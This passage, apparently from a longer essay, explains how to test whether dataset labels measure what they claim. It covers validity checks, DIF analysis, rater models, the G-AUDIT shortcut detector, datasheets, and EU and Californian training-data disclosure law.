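where a and b are fixed numbers. The equation implies that equally good employees earn the same, apart from luck, whatever their department, gender or skill at negotiating. Few managers would accept that if someone asked them, but nobody has to ask when the column is simply labelled "quality".

### Seven questions about the salary column

Jacobs and Wallach turn each kind of validity into a question. The answers in the table are for the invented company.

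| Kind of validity | Question | Answer for the salary column |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the figures look plausible? | Yes. Senior staff are near the top and trainees near the bottom |
| Content | Does the column cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No. It includes skill at negotiating and leaves out help given to colleagues |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures already known to be sound? | Weakly. Many people with excellent reviews earn little |
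| Discriminant | Does it follow something it should not? | Yes. Men earn more than women with the same reviews |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes that did not go into it? | Partly. It predicts sales, but not whether projects finish on time |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people already believe about the construct? | No. New staff improve quickly, but their pay stays the same until the annual review |
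| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | The company favours applicants who were already well paid |

Content validity also depends on whether people agree about what the construct means and whether the calculation combines its parts sensibly. The company's managers may disagree about whether quality includes helping colleagues. Someone who earned £40,000 in two of the three years and took unpaid parental leave in the other has an average of £26,667, so the year of leave lowers their measured quality.

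Comparing an instrument with other measures helps only if those measures are sound. The company's bonuses would probably agree closely with its salaries, because the same managers set both. Jacobs and Wallach similarly warn that COMPAS scores would probably match those of other tools that use arrests to represent crime. Disagreement between measures can be more informative. Jacobs and Wallach describe a teacher, Sarah Wysocki, who got a low score from a "value-added" model, which rates teachers by changes in their students' test results. Her principal, colleagues and students' parents had all given her excellent reviews.

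To check predictive validity here, a team must test whether salary predicts anything else that a good employee should achieve. Machine learning teams may think they have already done this because they routinely test models on data kept out of training, but that test only measures how well the model predicts salary.

Jacobs argues that consequences should count towards validity because using a measure changes the thing it measures, but concedes that they are not obviously part of it. An accurate measure can still do harm when people misuse it. But if the company hires people for their past salaries and also bases its offers on those salaries, its next dataset will make the well-paid applicants look like even better employees.

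Answering these questions takes little effort, but the answers depend on what the team already knows or suspects. A team that has never heard of a gender pay gap may not look for one. Other tests can produce evidence that nobody on the team expected.

### Measuring everyone a second way

The most informative test is to measure everyone again with a method that does not share the first one's faults, as UK Biobank did when it tested all its volunteers' blood. The company could give all 2,000 staff the same work task and have outsiders mark it without knowing who did it. Suppose men and women both average 70 points out of 100, but among the people who score 70, men earn £40,000 on average and women £36,000. If the task is a fair measure of quality, the salary column underrates women with that score by £4,000 relative to men.

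Everyone, or at least a random sample, has to take part, because managers who chose the participants might choose the people they already pay well. A random sample of a few hundred people costs less and can still provide the error rates that correction formulas require.

A gap between two measures does not show which of them is wrong. For example, the task may leave out teamwork, which some salaries reflect. The comparison will also miss any fault that both measures share. A timed written task might penalise people working in their second language, and if the company underpays them too, the two measures will agree. The comparison also excludes applicants the company rejected, because the company has neither a salary nor a task score for them.

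### Giving people different versions at random

Suppose the company stops using salary to measure quality and instead pays annotators to read summaries of its employees' work and label each employee "high quality" or not. One version of the annotation screen shows the definition of quality above each summary, and the other puts it behind a link. If the company randomly assigns annotators to the two versions and gives both groups the same summaries, any difference in the labels that is too large to be due to chance must come from the screens.

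The hard part is collecting enough labels. Suppose one screen produces "high quality" labels 27% of the time and the other 32%, which is about the gap between two of the layouts in the earlier experiment with five annotation screens. For a test at the 5% level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when the screens make no difference, and with an 80% chance of detecting the real gap, the number of labels for each version is

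n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The normal-curve values for a 5% significance level and 80% power are 1.96 and 0.84. With p₁ = 0.27 and p₂ = 0.32, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.0025, or about 1,300 labels per version.

This assumes that every label is independent of the others, but labels from the same annotator resemble one another because some people are stricter than others. If each annotator gives m labels and the correlation between them is ρ, the company must multiply the total by

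1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 labels per annotator and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. The company therefore needs about 4,500 labels per version, from 90 annotators.

Hiring more annotators is more effective than asking each for more labels. At 10 labels each, the multiplier falls to 1.45, and about 1,900 labels from 190 people are enough. With only 20 annotators per version, no number of labels would be enough, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 20/0.05, or 400, independent labels. The company would need roughly four times as many labels to detect that the gap between the screens is five points larger for women's summaries than for men's.

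A language model can label every item with every version, so there is no need to assign versions at random.

A difference between randomly assigned groups is strong evidence that the design changes the answers, but it does not show which version is right. Random assignment also cannot reveal a fault that both versions share. If both screens display each employee's job title and annotators are impressed by grand titles, the labels from the two screens will be equally distorted.

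### Asking again

Repeating a measurement when nothing has changed shows how much of it is noise. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, whose value-added score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Repeating a measurement can also reveal a faulty rule. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system calculated claimants' monthly income by adding up the wages they received in a one-month period that began when they made their claim. Someone whose monthly pay of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and 29 April could have both payments counted in one period and appear to earn £2,000 a month. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have noticed this if they had recalculated people's incomes with different starting dates.

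When people supply the answers, a team can repeat some of the questions later, as in PRISM's repeated ratings. A changed answer isn't always an error, because a supervisor may rate an employee differently after the employee has improved. The team can also reword the questions. A supervisor who agrees both that an employee "works well alone" and that the employee "needs close supervision" is probably agreeing with whatever statement is on the form.

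A stable error passes this test easily. The payroll system will report the same salary however often someone looks it up.

### Interviewing the people who answered

Researchers can learn what annotators thought a question meant by asking a few of them to put it in their own words, think aloud while they answer and explain their choice. Repetition and random assignment don't reveal this. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* combined statistics with qualitative methods because, it argues, comparing workers' labels with questionnaires about their beliefs gives only limited insight into how they make sense of a task, or whether they try to set those beliefs aside to follow the instructions.

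Suppose the company asks supervisors whether each employee is "reliable". In interviews, some supervisors explain that they said yes for people whose work is accurate, and others for people who are never off sick. The second interpretation penalises employees with chronic illnesses. A table of yes and no answers would not have shown this, and asking the same question again would have produced the same answers.

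A dozen interviews can show that people misunderstand a question, but not how common the misunderstanding is. People also cannot always explain their own judgements, and may give an interviewer a more respectable reason than the real one. Interviews are therefore most useful before the main data collection, when the company can still rewrite the question and compare the old and new wordings by assigning them to people at random.

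### Differential item functioning

Test publishers can check questions for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people from different groups who have the same level of the construct being measured tend to answer an item differently. The method needs several items that measure the same construct, so it doesn't work on a single salary column.

Suppose supervisors answer five yes-or-no questions about each employee instead. For each question, the model is

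log(p / (1 − p)) = aθ + d + δG + γθG

Here p is the probability of a "yes", θ is the employee's true quality, and G is 0 for women and 1 for men. The number a measures how strongly the answer depends on quality, and d measures how readily supervisors say yes to that question. If δ and γ are both zero, equally good men and women have the same chance of a "yes". If only δ is nonzero, one group has the same advantage, in log-odds, at every level of quality. If γ is nonzero, the gap changes with quality.

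Comparing how often men and women get a "yes" is not enough, because one group might really be better at the work. The test also has to account for each person's quality, θ, which nobody can observe, so the analyst has to estimate it from the same answers. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show why this is a problem. In a simple version where a is 1 and γ is 0 for every question, the analyst could add 0.8 to every man's θ and subtract 0.8 from every δ, and the model would predict exactly the same answers.

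The solution is to assume that at least one question, called an anchor, is fair and to fix its δ at zero. The table shows each question's δ under two choices of anchor, using Wallin and Huang's numbers with invented questions.

| Question about the employee | Anchor: meets deadlines | Anchor: is available outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Meets deadlines | 0 | −0.8 |
| Does accurate work | 0 | −0.8 |
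| Solves problems without help | 0 | −0.8 |
| Shows leadership | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Is available outside normal hours | 0.8 | 0 |
| *Men's average quality compared with women's* | *Equal* | *0.8 higher* |

In the first column, a man has a 65% chance of a "yes" for leadership and an equally good woman has a 50% chance. In the second, four questions seem biased against men, and men also seem to be better employees. The data fit both columns equally well, so we can only tell which anchor is fair by using knowledge from outside the data.

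If the analyst doesn't know of any fair question, they can assume that most of the questions are fair. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls this assumption reasonable, and warns that the problem has no definite answer without an assumption of this kind. In the example, this means treating the median δ as zero, which gives the first column again. If three of the five questions had favoured men by 0.6, an analyst making the same assumption would have called those three fair and the other two biased.

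Analysts can also remove suspicious questions from the anchors and repeat the analysis, but the result can depend on which questions they started with, according to *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021). Comparing questions in pairs needs no anchors. The gap between "shows leadership" and "meets deadlines" is 0.6 in both columns, so the two questions work differently, but the comparison cannot show which one is biased.

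The method cannot detect the bias if supervisors underrate women by the same amount on every question, because their answers would look the same as if women were worse employees. Only a measure from outside the form, such as the work task, could distinguish between the two explanations.

DIF analysis also needs a lot of data. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which studies school test questions, left out any question that fewer than 100 students in either group had answered, and averaged more than 1,300 boys and 1,300 girls per question. If each message counts as an item, a dataset with three annotators per message has far fewer responses per item.

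The numbers are easier to manage if annotators answer the same short questionnaire about every message. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* applied a related test to hate speech ratings and found that people's answer patterns differed with age and personality. The results do not directly show how those people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

### Strict raters and broken scales

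Researchers can extend the same kind of model to separate the effects of the raters from those of the questions. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 comments, rated by 11,143 people who answered ten questions about each comment they rated. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial identity. These raters may have been oversensitive or may have noticed what others missed, and the model cannot be used to determine which.

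Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the same questions to nine language models. They used a model in which each step up the answer scale depends on four numbers:

log-odds of option k over option k − 1 = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for option k

On a working scale, the thresholds rise in order, so a comment must be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than "agree". The language models' thresholds were out of order for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so some of the middle options were never the most likely answer, however mild or hateful the comment.

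The models had a much higher threshold than people for marking a comment as dehumanising, violent or genocidal, but agreement statistics did not reveal this. On the violence question, the models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, which many teams would accept as good evidence of sound labels. The models' ranking of the comments was also close to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.916. A team that needs only a ranking could probably accept the higher threshold, but a team that counts calls for violence would get too few by human standards.

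### Looking for shortcuts in medical data

All these tests examine answers or records one column at a time, but a dataset can also contain a pattern that lets a model predict the right label from an irrelevant detail. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of skin images from two clinics with different cameras. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer and often placed a ruler next to the lesion. A model trained on these images could learn to treat the ruler or the camera as a sign of cancer, and would then be less reliable on photographs taken with a phone.

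Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool called G-AUDIT to find such shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. The paper describing it appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026. An earlier version, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), explains how G-AUDIT scores each recorded attribute, such as age, clinic or image size, on two measures.

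Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. The tool calculates it as mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label Y from knowing the attribute A:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose half the lesions are cancerous, and rulers appear in 80% of the images of cancer and 20% of the others. Uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit before we know whether the image contains a ruler and 0.72 bits after, so the utility is 0.28 bits. If rulers were equally common in both sets of images, the utility would be zero.

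Detectability is how well a program can recognise the attribute from the image alone. To measure it, the tool trains a neural network to predict the attribute and compares the predictions with the records. An attribute is dangerous only if it scores high on both measures, because a model cannot use an attribute that it cannot detect in the image.

A network can predict an attribute that leaves no trace in the images if the attribute is more common with one diagnosis. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with an invented attribute that was more common among cancerous lesions. In an earlier version of the method, a network predicted the attribute far better than chance by recognising the cancers. The tool therefore measures detectability by how well the network predicts an attribute among images with the same diagnosis. With this correction, the invented attribute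 scored about zero.

Pavlak and colleagues also planted visible flaws, such as image compression, in 36 combinations of type and strength. Their method detected 32 and missed four, all involving very light compression that had almost no effect on the models trained for diagnosis. When they applied the method to HAM10000, a popular collection of skin images from two sites, the greatest concern was the site an image came from, followed by skin type, rulers and ink markings.

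G-AUDIT has since given similar results on other kinds of data. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports that the riskiest attributes in a set of images were height, width and year of collection. In a set of health records that researchers use to study stigmatising language, the clinical specialty was a greater risk than the patient's race or sex for several tasks, so an auditor who checked only race and sex would have missed it.

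The scores rank attributes within one dataset but do not measure how much harm each could do. To estimate that harm, the researchers add an artificial mark that a model can always detect, vary how closely it follows the label, and test the model on data where the relationship is reversed. The fall in accuracy is roughly the largest that a real attribute with the same utility could cause.

The tool can check only attributes that someone recorded. If nobody noted which images contain rulers, it cannot rank rulers as a risk. Its users also need medical knowledge to tell a bias from a real symptom, because both score high on the two measures. The calculation also treats the labels as correct. If the company ran the tool on the salary data, the result could show that gender is visible in CVs and predicts salary, but not whether salary measures quality.

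Other tools look for shortcuts in the embeddings that medical models produce, but a single detection method can give false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* compared 12 methods on simulated data, and three of them reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms. But only five detected the planted shortcut when it was weak, so a team that adopts this rule has judged that avoiding false alarms matters more than catching weak shortcuts.

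### Which test for which fault

| Test | Random error | Error that affects everyone alike | Error that differs between groups | Uneven choice of people or cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity questions | Rarely | Suggest where to look | Suggest where to look | Suggest where to look |
| Second measurement of everyone | Partly | Yes, unless both measures share it | Yes, unless both measures share it | Only among the people measured |
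| Random assignment of versions | No | Only if the versions differ in it | Only if the versions differ in it, and with large samples | No |
| Repeated and reworded items | Yes | Rewording may reveal it | Rarely | No |
| Interviews | No | Misunderstandings, but not how common they are | Misunderstandings, but not how common they are | No |
| Differential item functioning | No | No | Yes, unless most items share it | No |
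| G-AUDIT | No | No | Only by pointing to a suspicious attribute | Yes, if someone recorded the relevant attribute |

Several tests can show that someone has made a value judgement, but no result could show that the judgement is correct, so the table has no column for value judgements. When DIF analysis flags "is available outside normal hours", the company learns that men get more yeses than women who are equally good employees. Wallin and Huang stress that a flagged item is not necessarily unfair and calls for a closer look at its content and purpose. The statistics are the same whether the company thinks availability is part of being a good employee or mostly reflects who looks after children. In the first case, its model of quality was incomplete and the question can stay, while in the second the question should go.

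A random comparison can have the same effect. If supervisors say yes more often to "Would you hire this person again?" than to "Is this person excellent?", neither wording is a mistake, and the company has to decide which it cares about. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) likewise say in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* that their method for defining unfairness brings out the assumptions behind a measure so that experts and the people affected can discuss them, but does not resolve their disagreements.

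Even a test for bias requires a decision about which differences count as bias. When ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly gave high-risk scores to Black defendants more often than to white defendants, the tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that defendants scored as high-risk were equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white. Both claims can be true. Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another are rearrested. In each group, a tool flags 70% of the people who are rearrested, and 70% of the people it flags are rearrested. It then flags 30% of the people who are not rearrested in the first group, but only 13% in the second.

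If the two groups' rearrest rates differ, no adjustment can make all of these figures equal for both unless the tool predicts perfectly. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the dispute was about what fairness means. Northpointe's standard requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while ProPublica's requires similar error rates for both groups. An auditor who checks only one standard is therefore choosing one definition of fairness over the other.

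## Documentation, dataset histories and legal duties

An outsider can run few of these tests without knowing how the creators made the dataset. For example, an auditor comparing two annotation screens has to know what the original screen showed. Creators know such details when they finish, but few of them stay with the data. MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024) reports that information about origins and permitted uses often disappears as developers combine datasets into larger collections.

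### What datasheets and data statements ask

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the same for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which they first circulated in 2018. Their form has 57 questions, running from why someone created the dataset to who will maintain it. In paraphrase, these bear most directly on instruments:

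- What device, software or human procedure collected the data, and how did the creators check that it worked?
- Did the creators observe the data directly, did people report it about themselves, or did someone infer it, for example with a model that guesses age?
- If the data are a sample, what are they a sample of, and how did the creators choose the cases?
- Who did the collecting, and how much did they earn?
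- If each item has a label, what is it?
- Did the creators keep the raw data as well as the cleaned and labelled version?
- What should nobody use the dataset for?

Creators should read the questions about the dataset's contents and collection before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans, and answer them afterwards. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the answers, because they want creators to think about their choices.

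Bender and Friedman's data statements, also from 2018, serve a similar purpose for collections of text and speech. A data statement records which variety of a language the data contain, who the speakers and annotators were, and in what situation people spoke or wrote. This information would have been useful to anyone downloading the collection of abusive tweets that annotators in Venezuela helped label.

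Datasheets are meant to make creators reflect on their assumptions, but none of the 57 questions directly covers what construct a label stands for or which errors the creators preferred. A team can therefore answer every question truthfully and still hide its value judgements. The table shows how the forum's team might describe its 2,000 messages.

| Question | Typical entry | Entry that names the judgement |
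|---|---|---|
| What is the label? | "Abusive (1) or not abusive (0), by majority vote of three trained annotators." | "1 means that at least two of three annotators thought the message attacked a protected group. We did not count insults aimed at one member for other reasons. We required two votes because we would rather miss some abuse than delete harmless messages." |
| Is any information missing? | "There are no missing values." | "Annotators could not see the earlier messages in a thread, so some threats have a 0. They had no 'cannot tell' button." |
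| What should nobody use it for? | "Users should consider whether the data suit their application." | "Measuring how common abuse is, because we collected only messages that members had reported. Banning people automatically, because we chose the voting rule with single deletions in mind." |

To write the longer entries, the team only has to write down its reasons, without taking new measurements. The entries don't show that the team was right to ignore insults aimed at one member of a group, but someone who suffers those insults could now object to a specific sentence.

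### Datasheets in use

Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on two well-known datasets, which they chose because the creators had documented them unusually well. They still had to answer "unknown" to some questions about one of them, a collection of film reviews. Creators who put off documenting a dataset may find that nobody remembers the answers.

Product teams at two technology companies also tried the form. They were more likely to answer ethical and legal questions when these appeared next to related technical ones than when they were in a separate section, so the final version has no such section. Gebru and colleagues also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They give no figures for either observation.

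According to Gebru and colleagues, academic researchers have released datasets with datasheets, and product teams at Microsoft, Google and IBM have begun trying them out. A completed datasheet may still contain very little information, as the typical entries above show.

Adoption of datasheets is also weak evidence that they change what users do. A developer can download a dataset without opening its datasheet, or read a warning and use the data anyway because a deadline is near.

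Datasheets also take time to write, and Gebru and colleagues concede that organisations would have to change their working practices and incentives to allow for this. Datasheets suit a finished dataset better than one that changes every day. The people who write them cannot foresee every later use, or report a bias against a group if they do not know who belongs to it.

### Researching a dataset's history

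Dataset creators leave some choices out of a datasheet because they seem too obvious to mention. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, propose recovering these choices by writing a "genealogy" of the dataset, a method they take from the philosopher Michel Foucault. A genealogy traces how a practice came about so that people can see how it might have been different.

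Some researchers compare popular datasets to infrastructure, which people stop noticing when it works. Machine learning researchers return to the same few datasets partly because the datasets are cheap and easy to work with, which is also part of why biologists study fruit flies. Once enough people use a dataset, a better score on it starts to count as progress in the field, and the dataset's categories come to seem natural.

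The proposed research has four questions, each with its own methods:

1. How do creators describe and justify their decisions? Researchers read the papers and documentation as texts, looking for what they leave unsaid as well as what they say.
2. How did particular datasets come about? Researchers study a few influential ones in depth and interview the people who created them and worked on them.
3. How did those datasets become authoritative? Researchers trace citations and the links between institutions.
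4. How do people collect and label data now? Researchers spend time in computer science laboratories, because the negotiations behind a dataset often leave no record.

Three of the team later published the study of 113 computer vision datasets, which addresses the first question. For the second, a researcher would need to look beyond ImageNet's own papers and ask why a database of English nouns became a list of kinds of people, and what the workers who checked the photographs could do if a category made no sense.

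Histories of this kind take a long time to compile, and they rely on the memories of people who may prefer a flattering version. They also don't measure a tool's effects. The origin of C4's blocklist helps explain why it suits web pages so badly, but researchers had to count the removed pages to find out which dialects and subjects it affected most.

Denton and colleagues argue that seeing inside a system is of little use to people who cannot change it. They hope that dataset histories will give people grounds to contest a dataset.

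### Who has the power to define the labels

In 2015 Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North American users because its software did not recognise their names as real. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022) accept that it is not wrong to blame a lack of such names in the training data and to add more. But they object that this leaves out the larger questions of who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs a real-name policy at all.

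They make the same objection to research on biased annotators. Much of it treats annotators' opinions as distorting otherwise correct labels, although annotators are usually applying definitions that a client wrote. Workers who question the instructions risk losing access to the platform. In the authors' own research, annotators in Argentina earned the equivalent of $1.80 an hour, and a retired woman in Venezuela did the work because her monthly pension was worth about $1. People in that position are unlikely to tell a client that its categories are bad. High agreement between annotators may therefore partly reflect how closely they followed instructions.

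Miceli and colleagues think datasheets have a similar weakness. A datasheet may list the racial categories in a dataset without explaining how anyone matched a face to a category, which can make the categories look like facts of nature. A datasheet also separates a dataset's "creators" from its "consumers", but when a company orders labelled data to its own specification, the consumer has made many of the most important decisions.

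A defender of bias research can reply that people can correct measured errors without settling who ought to have power. An oximeter that reads too high compared with a blood sample puts patients at risk whoever owns the manufacturer, and a better light source would help them even if people disagreed about the politics of medicine. The maker of the health-cost software removed most of the measured bias by changing one label. Miceli and colleagues concede that efforts to remove bias sometimes reduce harm. Delaying such repairs until power is distributed more fairly would leave the people Miceli and colleagues want to protect worse off.

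The reply depends on a standard that both sides accept, such as a blood test. No comparable test can show whether a name is real or a joke is hateful, so the person who writes the definition also decides what counts as an error. Correcting an error can also make matters worse. Miceli and colleagues give the example of face recognition that becomes more accurate for dark-skinned people, which an oppressive government could then use more effectively against them. Someone also has to agree to make the correction. The researchers who found the fault in the health-cost software had no authority to change the label and needed the manufacturer's cooperation.

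A datasheet could cover part of this with little extra effort by recording who wrote the definitions, who paid for the work and whether annotators could challenge an instruction. The existing form includes questions about funding and pay.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this reflection from providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many programs that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must manage their training, validation and testing data in ways that suit the system's purpose. This includes formulating their assumptions, particularly about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent".

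The invented company that ranked job applicants using its employees' salaries would have to state its assumption that salary measures quality. It would also have to examine its data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against any it found. The article places particular emphasis on systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as those that use crime predictions to direct police patrols, which then produce new crime records.

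The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's plain-language summary omits that qualification, although hardly any real dataset could meet the standard without it. The article has no criteria for an acceptable assumption. A provider that wrote "we assume that pay reflects performance" would have formulated one, and a regulator would have to rely on the other requirements to argue that the data were unsuitable.

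Looking for bias often requires sensitive information that a provider would not otherwise hold, such as people's ethnicity or health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the rules on using such data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended them. Providers of high-risk systems may process the data only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

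Other developers, and organisations that use AI systems, now have the same permission, but this article does not require them to look for bias. The safeguards protect people's privacy but make it harder for outside researchers to repeat a provider's test.

The 2026 amendments also postponed Article 10. The Act's rules generally apply from 2 August 2026, but *Article 113* now delays the rules for high-risk uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, until 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

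Lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have complied. The bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Providers will have a duty to examine their assumptions, but they therefore have little official detail about how thorough they must be.

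### Public summaries of training data

Two other laws already require developers to publish information about their data. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using an official template. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" in 12 categories. Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026) point out in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that the California law also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model.

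| | Article 10 | Article 53 | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Main subject | How the provider chose, prepared and checked the data | What content went into training | Sources, ownership, personal data, cleaning and synthetic data |
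| Audience | Regulators and assessment bodies | The public | The public |
| Must address what the data should measure | Yes | No | No |

The European template covers every stage from initial training to later adjustment, but Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises it for accepting broad ranges where campaigners had wanted exact figures for size and composition. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard, who collects the published summaries, also calls the template deliberately modest.

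Even so, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that only four providers had published summaries by March 2026, all for small or open-source models. Enforcement began only in August 2026, so companies faced no immediate penalty for not publishing at the time of this count.

### Contents without reasons

Orr argued in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (October 2026) that better compliance would not solve the problem. The summaries list what went into a dataset, but people who want to hold a company to account also need to know why it made its choices. OpenAI's Californian disclosure, for example, names publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Mistral's and Google's descriptions in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* are nearly interchangeable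 with it.

Orr gives the example of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. The leading companies do not disclose how their crawlers discover pages or which pages they collect first. Research on other crawlers has found that such settings can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A summary that says "publicly available web pages" would be accurate whichever settings a company used.

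This criticism is a little too strong for the Californian law as written, since two of its 12 categories concern purposes. Developers must describe how their datasets serve the purpose of the system and why they cleaned or modified the data. But "to improve quality" would probably pass as an answer, and developers can mean different things by quality, as the filters trained on Wikipedia and on Reddit links show. A useful answer would name the texts the developer used as examples of good text and explain why it chose them.

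Orr observes that documentation tends to turn a series of improvised decisions into a neat story afterwards. A company that had to publish its reasons could do the same, and might sincerely believe the story. Dated drafts of the labelling instructions, including definitions the team tried and dropped, would be harder to rework in this way.

Companies also object on grounds of secrecy. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013, arguing that it violates the US Constitution by taking trade secrets (Fifth Amendment) and compelling speech (First Amendment). In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law temporarily. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), on 18 November xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that refusal, and the court had not published a decision ten days later. LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects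 the ruling to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws, because such cases depend largely on how strictly judges examine a duty to publish information.

Cost is the other common objection. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues in *AI Model Facts* that disclosure rules burden small companies most, because large ones already have lawyers to check every statement. The firm has an interest in the matter, but the digital rights group EFF makes a similar case against AB 412, a proposed California law that would require developers to list the copyrighted works they used. In Techdirt in June 2026, EFF staff argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies and that much of the required information does not exist, since the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against.

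This argument is much weaker against a duty to explain choices. Identifying the owner of every image on the web may be impossible, but a team that told its annotators what "harmful" meant can quickly publish that definition. Trade secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because a filter's design or the instructions to raters may be worth more to a competitor than a list of sources. Letting regulators see the reasons in confidence, as the AI Act will for high-risk systems, reduces that risk, but it also leaves the people whom the labels describe unable to read or dispute the definitions.
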